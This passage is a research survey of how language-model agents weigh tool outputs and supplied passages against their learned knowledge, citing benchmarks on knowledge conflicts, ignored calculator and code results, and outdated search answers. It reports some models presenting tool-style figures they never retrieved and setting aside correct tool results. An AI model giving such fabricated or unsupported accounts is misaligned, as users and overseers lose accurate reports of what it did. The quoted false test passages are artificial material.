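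The 2025 *Model Spec* also discourages models from putting numbers on their uncertainty unless the user asks, and recommends phrases such as "I think". This may suit conversation, but it makes stated trust harder to check, because it's unclear how often an agent should follow a calculator that it "thinks" is right.

Both companies present these standards as aims. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

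### Whether stated trust is only text

Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so when Claude says it trusts a code interpreter, it may be repeating what that document recommends, regardless of how it then uses the interpreter's output. A sceptic could argue more broadly that training makes models likely to write certain things about trust, and that these statements need not reflect any inner state that also guides the models' choices. If so, a gap between stated and revealed trust isn't a contradiction, because the model never had a single attitude behind both.

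Several of Bo and colleagues' results fit the view that models reproduce attitudes from human writing. All eight of the 2024 models tended to favour the human expert most on the same tasks as the people in Castelo's study. Models also rated "an expert algorithm" higher than "an algorithm", and "an LLM agent" lower. Bo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards algorithms by 2026 may partly reflect newer training text, which records the public's growing favour towards AI.

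In a more direct example from Aggarwal, a small model learned to decline unpredictable questions from 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. Every probability stated in those cases was either 90% or 10%. Under a strict output format, the trained model later gave an average confidence of 84.0% on questions it got right 57.2% of the time. Aggarwal attributes the inflated confidence to the numbers in the training examples.

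Someone could accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter much. A weather program has no beliefs, but anyone can check its 70% forecasts by counting how often rain follows. People can check an agent's statement that its calculator is right 99% of the time in the same way, and they will act on that statement whether or not it reflects a belief. Bo and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks ChatGPT whether to replace employees with automated tools. The model's stated opinion of algorithms could affect those employees even if it were unrelated to the model's own choices.

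Stated judgements can also influence choices, because what a model has already written becomes part of its input. Aggarwal told the models to classify each question before deciding what to do. With the full panel, they classified the outcome as inherently unpredictable 90% of the time. They committed after only 4 of 910 such classifications, a count that includes the runs with no data. The instruction cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

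The small trained model also did better when it could write out its reasoning before answering. It handled unpredictable questions well whenever the format allowed this. When the format required only a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning, and its performance varied from excellent to useless between training runs. The two formats were used with different questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

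These results show that a statement can guide a later choice, but not that the models held the judgement before being asked for it. The instruction to classify may have given them the idea of unpredictability. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, offering an explicit "unknowable" option also suppressed commitment.

A better reason to take the statements seriously is that some contain information the models don't use when making choices. The six open-weight models reported how much predictive edge they had on a mixture of answerable and unpredictable questions. The best cut-off on those reports, chosen with hindsight, sorted the questions correctly 83.7% of the time. The models' decisions to answer or decline were correct 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% excluding cases where they chose to search.

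Other statements were misleading. In the main experiment, when models committed, events they gave a probability of 55% to 65% happened only 35.3% of the time, while events they gave 35% to 45% happened 66.7% of the time.

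## When supplied text contradicts what a model has learned

A model receives a tool's output as text in the conversation, so whether an agent follows that output depends partly on how language models treat supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. Researchers have studied this since at least 2021, mostly in experiments without tools.

1. Ask the model a question with nothing else in the prompt, and record its answer.
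2. Write or find a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Put the passage in front of the same question and ask again.
4. Check whether the new answer matches the old one, the passage or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War, and it answered Germany. They then edited a sentence about the American declaration of war so that it named Taiwan instead. The model still answered Germany. To summarise many such trials they used a memorization ratio. If o is the share of trials in which the model repeats its original answer, and s the share in which it gives the substitute from the passage, the ratio is

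M = o / (o + s)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these can be common. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one set of Longpre's results in which the model gave the original answer (o) in 17% of trials and the substitute (s) in 47%. The ratio is therefore 27%, but in the other 36% of trials the model gave some other answer. For instance, when an edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of "Chile" or the original "the crazy chicken".

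### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Rongwu Xu and colleagues, sorts conflicts into three kinds, as summarised in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). In a context-memory conflict, supplied text contradicts what the model has learned. In an inter-context conflict, supplied passages contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

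An agent that searches the web will routinely find passages that conflict. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 factual questions with a single right answer. For about 25% of the questions, a person reading the results one at a time would have found more than one answer. Counting votes wouldn't have settled most of these conflicts, because only 29% of the conflicting sets had an answer that at least half of the results supported.

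A model may not reliably give the answer recorded for it, which complicates the standard experiment. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each model write a background passage supporting its own answer, then gave the passage back to it as evidence. On one set of questions, Llama2-70B changed its answer 2.3% of the time and Vicuna-33B 16.6% of the time, although nothing in the prompt contradicted their answers. Xie and colleagues dropped the questions on which the answer changed before they tested any conflicts.

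### Why the early results seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory. They trained T5, an older language model, to answer questions from one retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a large collection of factual questions, the model repeated its original answer in up to 20% of trials with an edited passage. After training on questions about news articles, the figure reached 75%. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

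Much of this memory came from the question-answering training itself. In one comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the ratio was 29.5% on questions the model had trained on, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in that training. The model also ignored passages more at test time when they trained it on less relevant passages, which more often lacked the answer.

Chen and colleagues found that a system that reads up to 100 passages at once kept to its learned answers far less. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the ratio on Natural Questions was 3.6%. Their other results point to training as the cause, rather than the number of passages read at test time. A system trained on 100 passages and tested on only one had a ratio of 1.5%, while a system trained and tested on one passage had a ratio of 14.1%. A single training passage contained the answer about half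 the time, and a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time. In terms of the odds rule, the systems learned something about t, the reliability of the source, during training and applied it to whatever they read later. A second collection of questions showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

An experiment by Longpre and colleagues supports this reading. When they added edited passages to the training set, with the edited answer marked as correct, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. For new questions with unfamiliar answers, accuracy on unedited passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

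Memory still influenced the system's answers when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, splitting the evidence evenly. The system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. Its confidence did not reliably reflect the conflict. On Natural Questions, the probability it assigned to the correct answer dropped in only about half of the cases, and changing all the passages lowered it hardly more often than changing a quarter of them.

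Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping one name for another made weak test passages, because the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., which seems reasonable given the garbled source. They therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the government's website and the royal palace. Models that had kept their original answers when names were swapped readily gave the false answers supported by these fluent passages. But when given one passage for each answer, the models tended to favor the one that agreed with their memory, much as Chen's system had.

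The early studies' results conflicted less than they seemed to. Longpre's model was trained on unreliable passages and then tested on implausible ones. By contrast, a modern assistant given one well-written false passage usually follows it.

### Small errors, large errors and real documents

These studies mostly tested whether a model would give up a correct answer. Wu and colleagues' ClashEval also covers the reverse case, in which only the document is right. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The table shows how six models responded when either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither.

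| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: followed the document | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

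All six models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document had the right one. They differed mainly in how often they followed a wrong document, which Claude Opus did about half as often as GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues multiplied correct numbers in documents by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced correct names with similar, invented or joke names ("Bob Green" might become "Blob Lawnface"). The further off a document's value was, the less often models adopted it. In one case, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg. This case doesn't fit the trend exactly, since 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, but the trend held over the whole set.

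Models also followed documents more often when they had assigned a lower probability to their own first answer. Both tendencies are in the right direction under the odds rule, provided a model's confidence tracks its accuracy at all. Neither was strong enough for the models to catch many of the moderate errors.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used real documents instead of false passages. They took questions that models got wrong from memory and supplied documents containing the right answer. Across six collections of questions and three open models, the models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. But they sometimes misread the document. Llama2-7B switched to the right answer 77% of the time on average and to a different wrong answer 21% of the time.

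In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one model said Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and it gave the same answer when shown a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether such mentions were responsible, Kortukov and colleagues appended the model's wrong answer to other documents after the words "Unrelated text". On one collection, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. Poor reading comprehension probably also plays a part. When the researchers blanked out the wrong answer in documents that contained it, models repeated it less often but were seldom more accurate, because they made other mistakes instead.

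When a model wrongly remembers a name, a page of search results is likely to mention that name in connection with something else.

### How the task changes the right response

In nearly all of this work, the experimenters chose in advance which source the model should use. Sun and colleagues varied that choice. They identified each model's existing answers to a set of questions, wrote passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers, and used the same passages in several tasks. The tasks included copying a sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, and answering from the model's own knowledge while ignoring the passage. Two others required presenting both sides.

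Contradictions hardly affected copying, but they lowered scores wherever the model had to use knowledge. The effects were largest in GPT-5.2, the newest of the six models. When told to rely on its own knowledge, it chose the expected answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages it agreed with. Under both instructions, then, it sometimes relied on the wrong source. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed the scores but not this pattern.

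The 33.7% measures how often GPT-5.2 kept to the answer it already held, which the task counted as "correct". The plausible passages came from collections in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so the other two-thirds of responses were not necessarily false, and a user might well have preferred the passage's answer.

The tasks that called for both sides come closest to testing disclosure. When GPT-5.2 received one passage that agreed with its knowledge and one that plausibly contradicted it, it scored 59.7 out of 100 for presenting both answers. It scored 66.6 when the contradiction was implausible. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise a fair account of the conflict rather than write one.

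Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of making a passage more persuasive. Adding an explanation of why the model's belief was wrong made models follow the passage more, which helped when they were supposed to use it and hurt when they weren't. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation helped at least as much on questions meant to be answered from the passage alone, and did less harm on the others. Repetition adds no evidence, so a model that follows a passage more because it is repeated is responding to something other than reliability.

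Models that grade other models' answers have the same difficulty. In 50 cases that required comparing an answer with a supplied reference, two people agreed closely with each other (0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while GPT-4o agreed less well with people (0.79). In one case, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer under review agreed, but it repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because it used its own medical knowledge, although it had been asked only to compare the two answers.

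### A framework with three regimes

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata proposed that the field had been comparing three different situations. When a model sees a single document and nothing elicits its own answer, the document's quality should matter most. When the model's answer and the document are both in the conversation, the outcome should depend on how firmly the model knows the fact. When the instructions specify a source, they should outweigh everything else.

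The tests used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, divided into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The contradiction was one unqualified sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." For the second situation, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's own recorded answer in the conversation as its earlier reply, then said that a new source disagreed and gave the sentence. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

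| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

With the sentence alone, fame made almost no difference except for Llama, but after the model had given its own answer, it made a clear difference for every model except Gemini. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when the prompt quoted its earlier answer after "You said", and 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply. DeepSeek's low figures are partly due to hedging, since a quarter of its replies in this condition matched neither answer.

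The third test used 100 of these questions with two sets of instructions. All five models gave the document's false answer every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. Gemini could evidently ignore a document, although it almost never did so without being told to.

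This is good evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence about trust. A model that names David Nutter when told to use only the document has followed the instruction and hasn't necessarily been fooled. The other prompt also included a warning that the document "may contain errors", so the two prompts differed in the information they gave about the source as well as in the task.

Two parts of the framework have less support. Jeripity Venkata infers the role of document quality by contrasting Longpre's and Xie's studies, but never varied quality on the same questions. The framework attributes Chen's low ratios to the number of passages, but systems trained on many passages also had a low ratio when they saw only one. In the fame comparison, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. Many of the answers they gave up must have been wrong already,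 presumably more of them in the obscure group, where switching from one wrong director to another doesn't reduce accuracy.

### How much depends on wording

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) casts doubt on whether a model has any fixed tendency to follow supplied text. The researchers tested 31 models with downloadable weights, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, they stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked what that country's capital was. They used over 47,000 pairings of countries and false capitals, plus smaller sets on athletes, authors, companies and languages.

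Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, as earlier work had suggested. This is partly because they know more of the answers. Several small models could not name the author of any book in the set even without a contradiction, so when they followed the prompt on those questions, they had no remembered answer for it to contradict. Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models give remembered answers 12.7 percentage points less often, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give them 20.9 points more often.

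The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the same false statement was followed by an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" instead of a question, it gave the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. Unrelated text could also change how often a model used the false claim. A paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised one small model's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%, while a similar insertion lowered another model's use by 38.8 points.

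One earlier result held up. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage, all 31 models followed the false claim more, by between 1 and 57 points. The effect of fame was less consistent. Seventeen of the models answered from memory more often when the country was more frequently mentioned, but the largest did not. This may not contradict Jeripity Venkata's result, since even a seldom-mentioned country is better documented than an obscure film.

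Fouilhé and colleagues fed raw text to every model, including those trained for conversation, so their percentages don't transfer directly to a working assistant. But given those percentages, it is risky to describe a model as trusting or stubborn based on one prompt. It is likewise risky to judge an agent's revealed trust in a tool from a single measurement.

### Inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it follows the prompt or what it has learned. Most language models are built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the word the model is processing, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position and seems to store much of what the model has learned. When the prompt gives London as Poland's capital, one head might carry "London" forward from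 the prompt while another raises the probability of "Warsaw".

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick reported in 2023 that some attention heads promoted the supplied answer and others promoted the remembered one, according to Fouilhé and colleagues. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Zhuoran Jin and others that switches off or alters selected "memory heads" or "context heads" to favour one source. If heads had fixed roles, a developer could in principle find the ones that favour memory and reduce their influence whenever a reliable tool had answered.

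Later work makes this look harder. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li, Chen and Tong found in 2025 that a head can switch between the two roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. An adjustment tuned on one kind of prompt may therefore fail or backfire on another. They responded with a two-step intervention, which Sun and colleagues count among the ways of steering a model without retraining it.

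Attention heads may be only part of the explanation. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2025 study of a hallucination detector called ReDeEP, which traced errors both to attention heads that lose information from the supplied text and to feed-forward layers that add too much remembered information.

Fouilhé and colleagues took a different approach and asked how far through the network the decision becomes visible. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. For each layer they computed

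Δ = log P(supplied answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive value means that the supplied answer is ahead. On average over 500 prompts, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network, in every model family tested. This shows where a preference becomes readable but not what produces it. Earlier layers may already have computed much of the preference in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

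### From a supplied passage to a tool return

An agent could be more or less likely to accept supplied text than the models in these experiments were. Those models were given passages they had not asked for, whereas an agent chooses a tool and writes the query. The result arrives in a message marked as tool output, which may carry more or less weight than the same words from a user. Choosing when to call a tool also changes which conflicts arise. Experimenters picked questions on which the model had a definite answer, but an agent that is free to decide will presumably search more often when it's unsure, and then it has better reason to accept the result.

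The models also had to answer from one passage or one fixed set of passages, with no way to check anything. An agent that doubts a search result can open the page, search again or try another tool, so an experiment that offers only two answers may make it look more credulous than it would be in use. The experiment may also make the agent look better than it would in use, since an agent does not have to use those options.

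Finally, the questions were about facts a model has to recall, such as capitals, film directors and drug doses. An agent with a calculator can also do the sum itself and compare the results. Its working then appears in the conversation with the tool's output. In Jeripity Venkata's second test, models gave up their answers less readily when their earlier replies were in the conversation. If the same is true of calculations, an agent that has already written 3,942 should be harder to correct than one that calls the calculator first.

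## Setting aside a correct tool result

A model that reasons through a problem and also runs code for it can get two different answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to label such contradictions in more than 32,000 responses from mathematics models that write and run Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction, and in more than half of those the model followed its own reasoning instead of the code's result.

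Following the code would not have prevented every error, because the code can be wrong too. Xu and colleagues counted the wrong answers that models gave even though the code had returned the right result, which they call "Tool Ignored" errors. These made up at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

Their main example is the agent that gave 18 as the minimum squared distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9 after its code had returned 17. Checking a single point with x² = 16 would have exposed the mistake, because y = −1 there and the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17. Some points on the curve do have a squared distance of 18, such as where it crosses the x-axis (x² = 18, y = 0), but they aren't the closest.

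These percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. SimpleTIR-7B, one of the models studied, solved 82.1% of the problems in the MATH-500 collection and 30.1% of those in Minerva. If 15% of its errors were of this kind, they would make up 2.7% of all its answers on MATH-500 and 10.5% on Minerva. The figures for wrong answers also exclude cases where a model rejected a faulty output and got the problem right, so they can't show whether these models overrule their code too often in general.

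The labelling adds some uncertainty. The labeller saw the question, a reference solution and the model's full response. For "Tool Ignored", the labeller was instructed to check whether the code's output was correct, but not whether the model had disregarded it. A model that accepted the output and then made a mistake in a later step could therefore have received the same label.

The models were also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and some of their instructions could have led them to doubt the tool's result. The prompt for the two SimpleTIR models describes the code's result as "only auxiliary, you can choose to believe or not believe it".

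### Values the model looks up

Soni's ToolFailBench gives the opposite instruction. Its finance prompt states that "the tool return is ground truth" and forbids the model to replace a returned value with a remembered one. Each of the test's five fields has 200 tasks, of which 150 need a tool and 50 don't. Soni invented the returns, so they are correct only by the test's definition. In one example, a tool returns a share price of $247.83, but a model has probably learned a price near $180. Answering $180 after the call counts as ignoring the result, and so does giving an empty or generic answer.

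Seventeen of the 19 models had result-ignore rates between 0.67% and 5.48%. The other two were older Llama models. The table shows a selection, and its last two columns are calculated from Soni's figures.

| Model | No valid call | Called, result ignored | Ignored, as share of calls | Ignored, as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
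| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 38.3% | 57.8% |

Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored a result. One likely reason is that before a call, the model has only the question, the instructions and the tool descriptions. If it can readily produce a price from training, it can answer with that. After a call, the returned number appears just before the answer, and models usually follow text they are given. The models may also have skipped the tool on the questions where they had learned the price most strongly, which would lower the rate of ignored results.

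The category is also broad, including refusals and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text and the software never ran. Soni left two other models out of the ranking. They made no valid calls on the tasks that needed one, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. The software that reads the calls may have partly caused one model's lack of valid calls.

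Finance had by far the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.24% across the 17 models, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have learned plausible values for share prices, price-to-earnings ratios and market capitalisations, which then compete with the values the tool returns. That makes sense, but the finance figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from the rule-based program alone, and the program and the two language-model judges agreed less in finance than in any other field (a kappa of 0.51).

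### When the tool is the weaker source

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often a model's memory and its tools disagree. They asked each question twice, telling the model to use only its memory the first time and only tools the second, and counted a conflict if the two answers differed. They discarded responses that didn't follow these instructions. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

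| Model | Conflicts | Only tool right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

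Cheng and colleagues report an average conflict rate of 49.8%, although the seven rates in their table average 39.9%. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and the sciences and least common in the humanities and social sciences. The rate often exceeded 70% on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks.

When only one source was right, the first three models' tools were right two to three times as often as their memory. For the other four models, memory was right more often. Groq-Llama-3 8B was right from memory about 32 times as often as with a tool, so under the odds rule it should have overruled its tools nearly every time. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, so these models probably chose the wrong tool, gave it the wrong input or misread its output. Cheng and colleagues list all three among the causes of conflict.

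They then asked each model to resolve its own conflicts between memory and the tool. GPT-4o gave a wrong final answer in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool had been right and 41.7% of those where only memory had been right. Given how often each case came up, it got about 58% of these conflicts right, whereas always taking the tool's answer would have got 73% right. This calculation uses the paper's formal definitions, but elsewhere the paper describes the same percentages as shares of all outputs.

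The attempted remedies had little effect. Warning the model about possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Rewording the question to ask about someone's opinion lowered it for four models, left one unchanged and raised it for two, including GPT-4o. Supplying extra retrieved documents worked best, lowering the rate by 1.9 to 19.7 points, but QwQ's two answers still disagreed on more than half of the questions. Even these reductions are hard to interpret, because the conflict rate falls whenever the two answers agree more often, whether or not the shared answer is right.

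### Search results about events after training

If a fact changed after a model's training ended, a current search result should nearly always be more reliable than the model's memory. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts for *Retrieved but Not Read*, including athletes' transfers, company revenues, deaths and revised drug labels. With search, the seven model configurations they compared answered 85.8% to 95.4% of open questions correctly, compared with 23.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without search.

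One failure involved PayPal, where Enrique Lores became chief executive on 1 March 2026. In a prompt dated 8 August, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss held the post. Luna searched PayPal's own site for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that he did, citing an out-of-date article. A search for the old answer tends to find pages that support it, so an outdated belief can affect the search results as well as the final answer.

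Many of the errors came from models not opening pages. When models answered from the short extracts on the results page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Models chose when to open a page, so that comparison alone doesn't establish the cause, but a smaller experiment provides stronger evidence. On 50 claims about athletes' clubs, Gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated club 14 times when it had to find the right page through search, and never when the page was already in the prompt. It had opened no page in any of the 14 failures. However, Qwen3-8b, a smaller model, still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims when the page was in the prompt.

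Some models cited pages that contradicted their own answers. On open questions that included a request for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to such a page, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers.

Walters and colleagues also used the logit lens and a related method to track two clubs through the layers of three models. Each prompt stated a footballer's old club and then included a page naming the new one. In Qwen3-8b's failures, the new club was ahead at the start of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final ones. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in Gemma the old club led throughout. So the page had some influence even when the final answer didn't reflect it. However, the prompt also stated the old club, so memory was not the only thing competing with the page, and the readings don't establish what caused the reversal.

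Published accounts describe chatbots outside the laboratory dismissing true reports as fakes. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch story carried by BusinessGhana, he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, and it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes. Karpathy had supplied this evidence himself, and a model has some reason to be more suspicious of a user's screenshots than of its own search. The model had no internet connection at first, and it accepted the date once it could get live information, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Mendelson (2026), in *Gaslit by AI*, gives a similar account of Microsoft's Copilot calling pasted news articles "fake", though this is one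 person's anecdote.

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) found that Gemini doubted results from its own searches. When he asked who leads the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense now uses, Gemini answered correctly. But its reasoning had described the search results as suspicious because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and concluded that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". When he asked about leading language models, its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 as fictional. Kaufman found that Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its stated distrust usually didn't stop it from using the results correctly.

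A third well-known case looks similar but has a different cause. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, and Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it. WIRED blamed such errors on the age of the training data. Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and its developer is unlikely to have retrained it in between. They blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Soni calls this failure skipping the tool, and it differs from setting aside a correct result because there was no search result to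 disbelieve.

Gemini's suspicion probably starts with a mistake about the date. A model has no clock, so unless the prompt gives the date, it has to guess from its training text, and it may not know when that text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events to find where their knowledge stops, put the end of Grok-4's knowledge at November 2024. That matches the developer's statement, but Grok-4 itself gave November 2023. If a model takes the present to be 2024, a news report dated 2026 seems to come from the future. Most text set in future years is forecast, fiction or satire, so the suspicion would be reasonable if the model had the date right, but the wrong date makes a good source look unreliable.

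Stating the date in the prompt should help, but Walters and colleagues did so in every prompt and still got outdated answers.

### Why the rates differ so much

Xu's mathematics models appear to ignore correct results far more often than Soni's do, partly because Xu and colleagues divide by errors and Soni divides by tasks. Ignored results account for between 3% and 26% of failures in Soni's 17 better models, a range that includes Xu's minimum of 15%. Cheng's much higher percentages instead measure how often two answers differ, whichever one the model finally gives.

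There is still reason to expect a model to overrule a tool more often when it can do the calculation itself. When a tool returns a share price, the model may have only a weak memory of a different number and no way to support it, whereas in a calculation it has written out a derivation line by line. The model then writes its answer from text that includes this derivation, and each step makes the wrong conclusion a more likely continuation. Jeripity Venkata's results for remembered facts are consistent with this.

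A model also has better grounds for doubting the output of a program it just wrote than for doubting a price feed, because small models often make programming mistakes, whereas a wrong price would mean that somebody else's service is broken. The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose takes this into account by using the model's confidence in its own code to decide whether to trust the output. Some of the overruling they counted may therefore have been reasonable, even though the output was correct.

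The instructions also differed. Soni's finance prompt required the model to follow the tool, while the SimpleTIR prompt made it optional. Neither study tested one model on both looked-up and computed values under the same instructions, so their figures can't separate the effect of a written derivation from that of the prompt.

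## Accepting a wrong tool result

The opposite error, accepting a wrong result, is easier to produce in a laboratory because experimenters only have to break the tool. *Tools Fail* (2024) did this with a calculator. It gave five models the same 300 generated problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations, along with the calculator's supposed output. If the right answer was 25, the output might be 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a reversed sign). This output appeared in the prompt with an instruction to refer to it, and the models did not call the calculator themselves.

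With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. A warning helped some of the weaker models a great deal. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the problems correctly without the warning and 81% when the prompt said the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked for a check. Command-R+ rose from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had less to gain, since they already scored 86% and 93%.

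The researchers then asked the models only to accept or reject each output, with half of the outputs correct. Without a warning or written reasoning, the five models judged between 62% and 92% of the outputs correctly. They could often reject a wrong output even when they had failed to answer correctly after being given it. Warnings made the smaller models accept fewer wrong outputs but also reject many correct ones.

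The rate at which models rejected wrong results followed the number of altered characters much more closely than the numerical distance from the correct answer. For example, changing 123 to 119 alters two digits but moves the value by only 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and moves the value by 246. For every model, rejection rates dropped sharply once the correct answer passed a million.

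### Three tools with altered results

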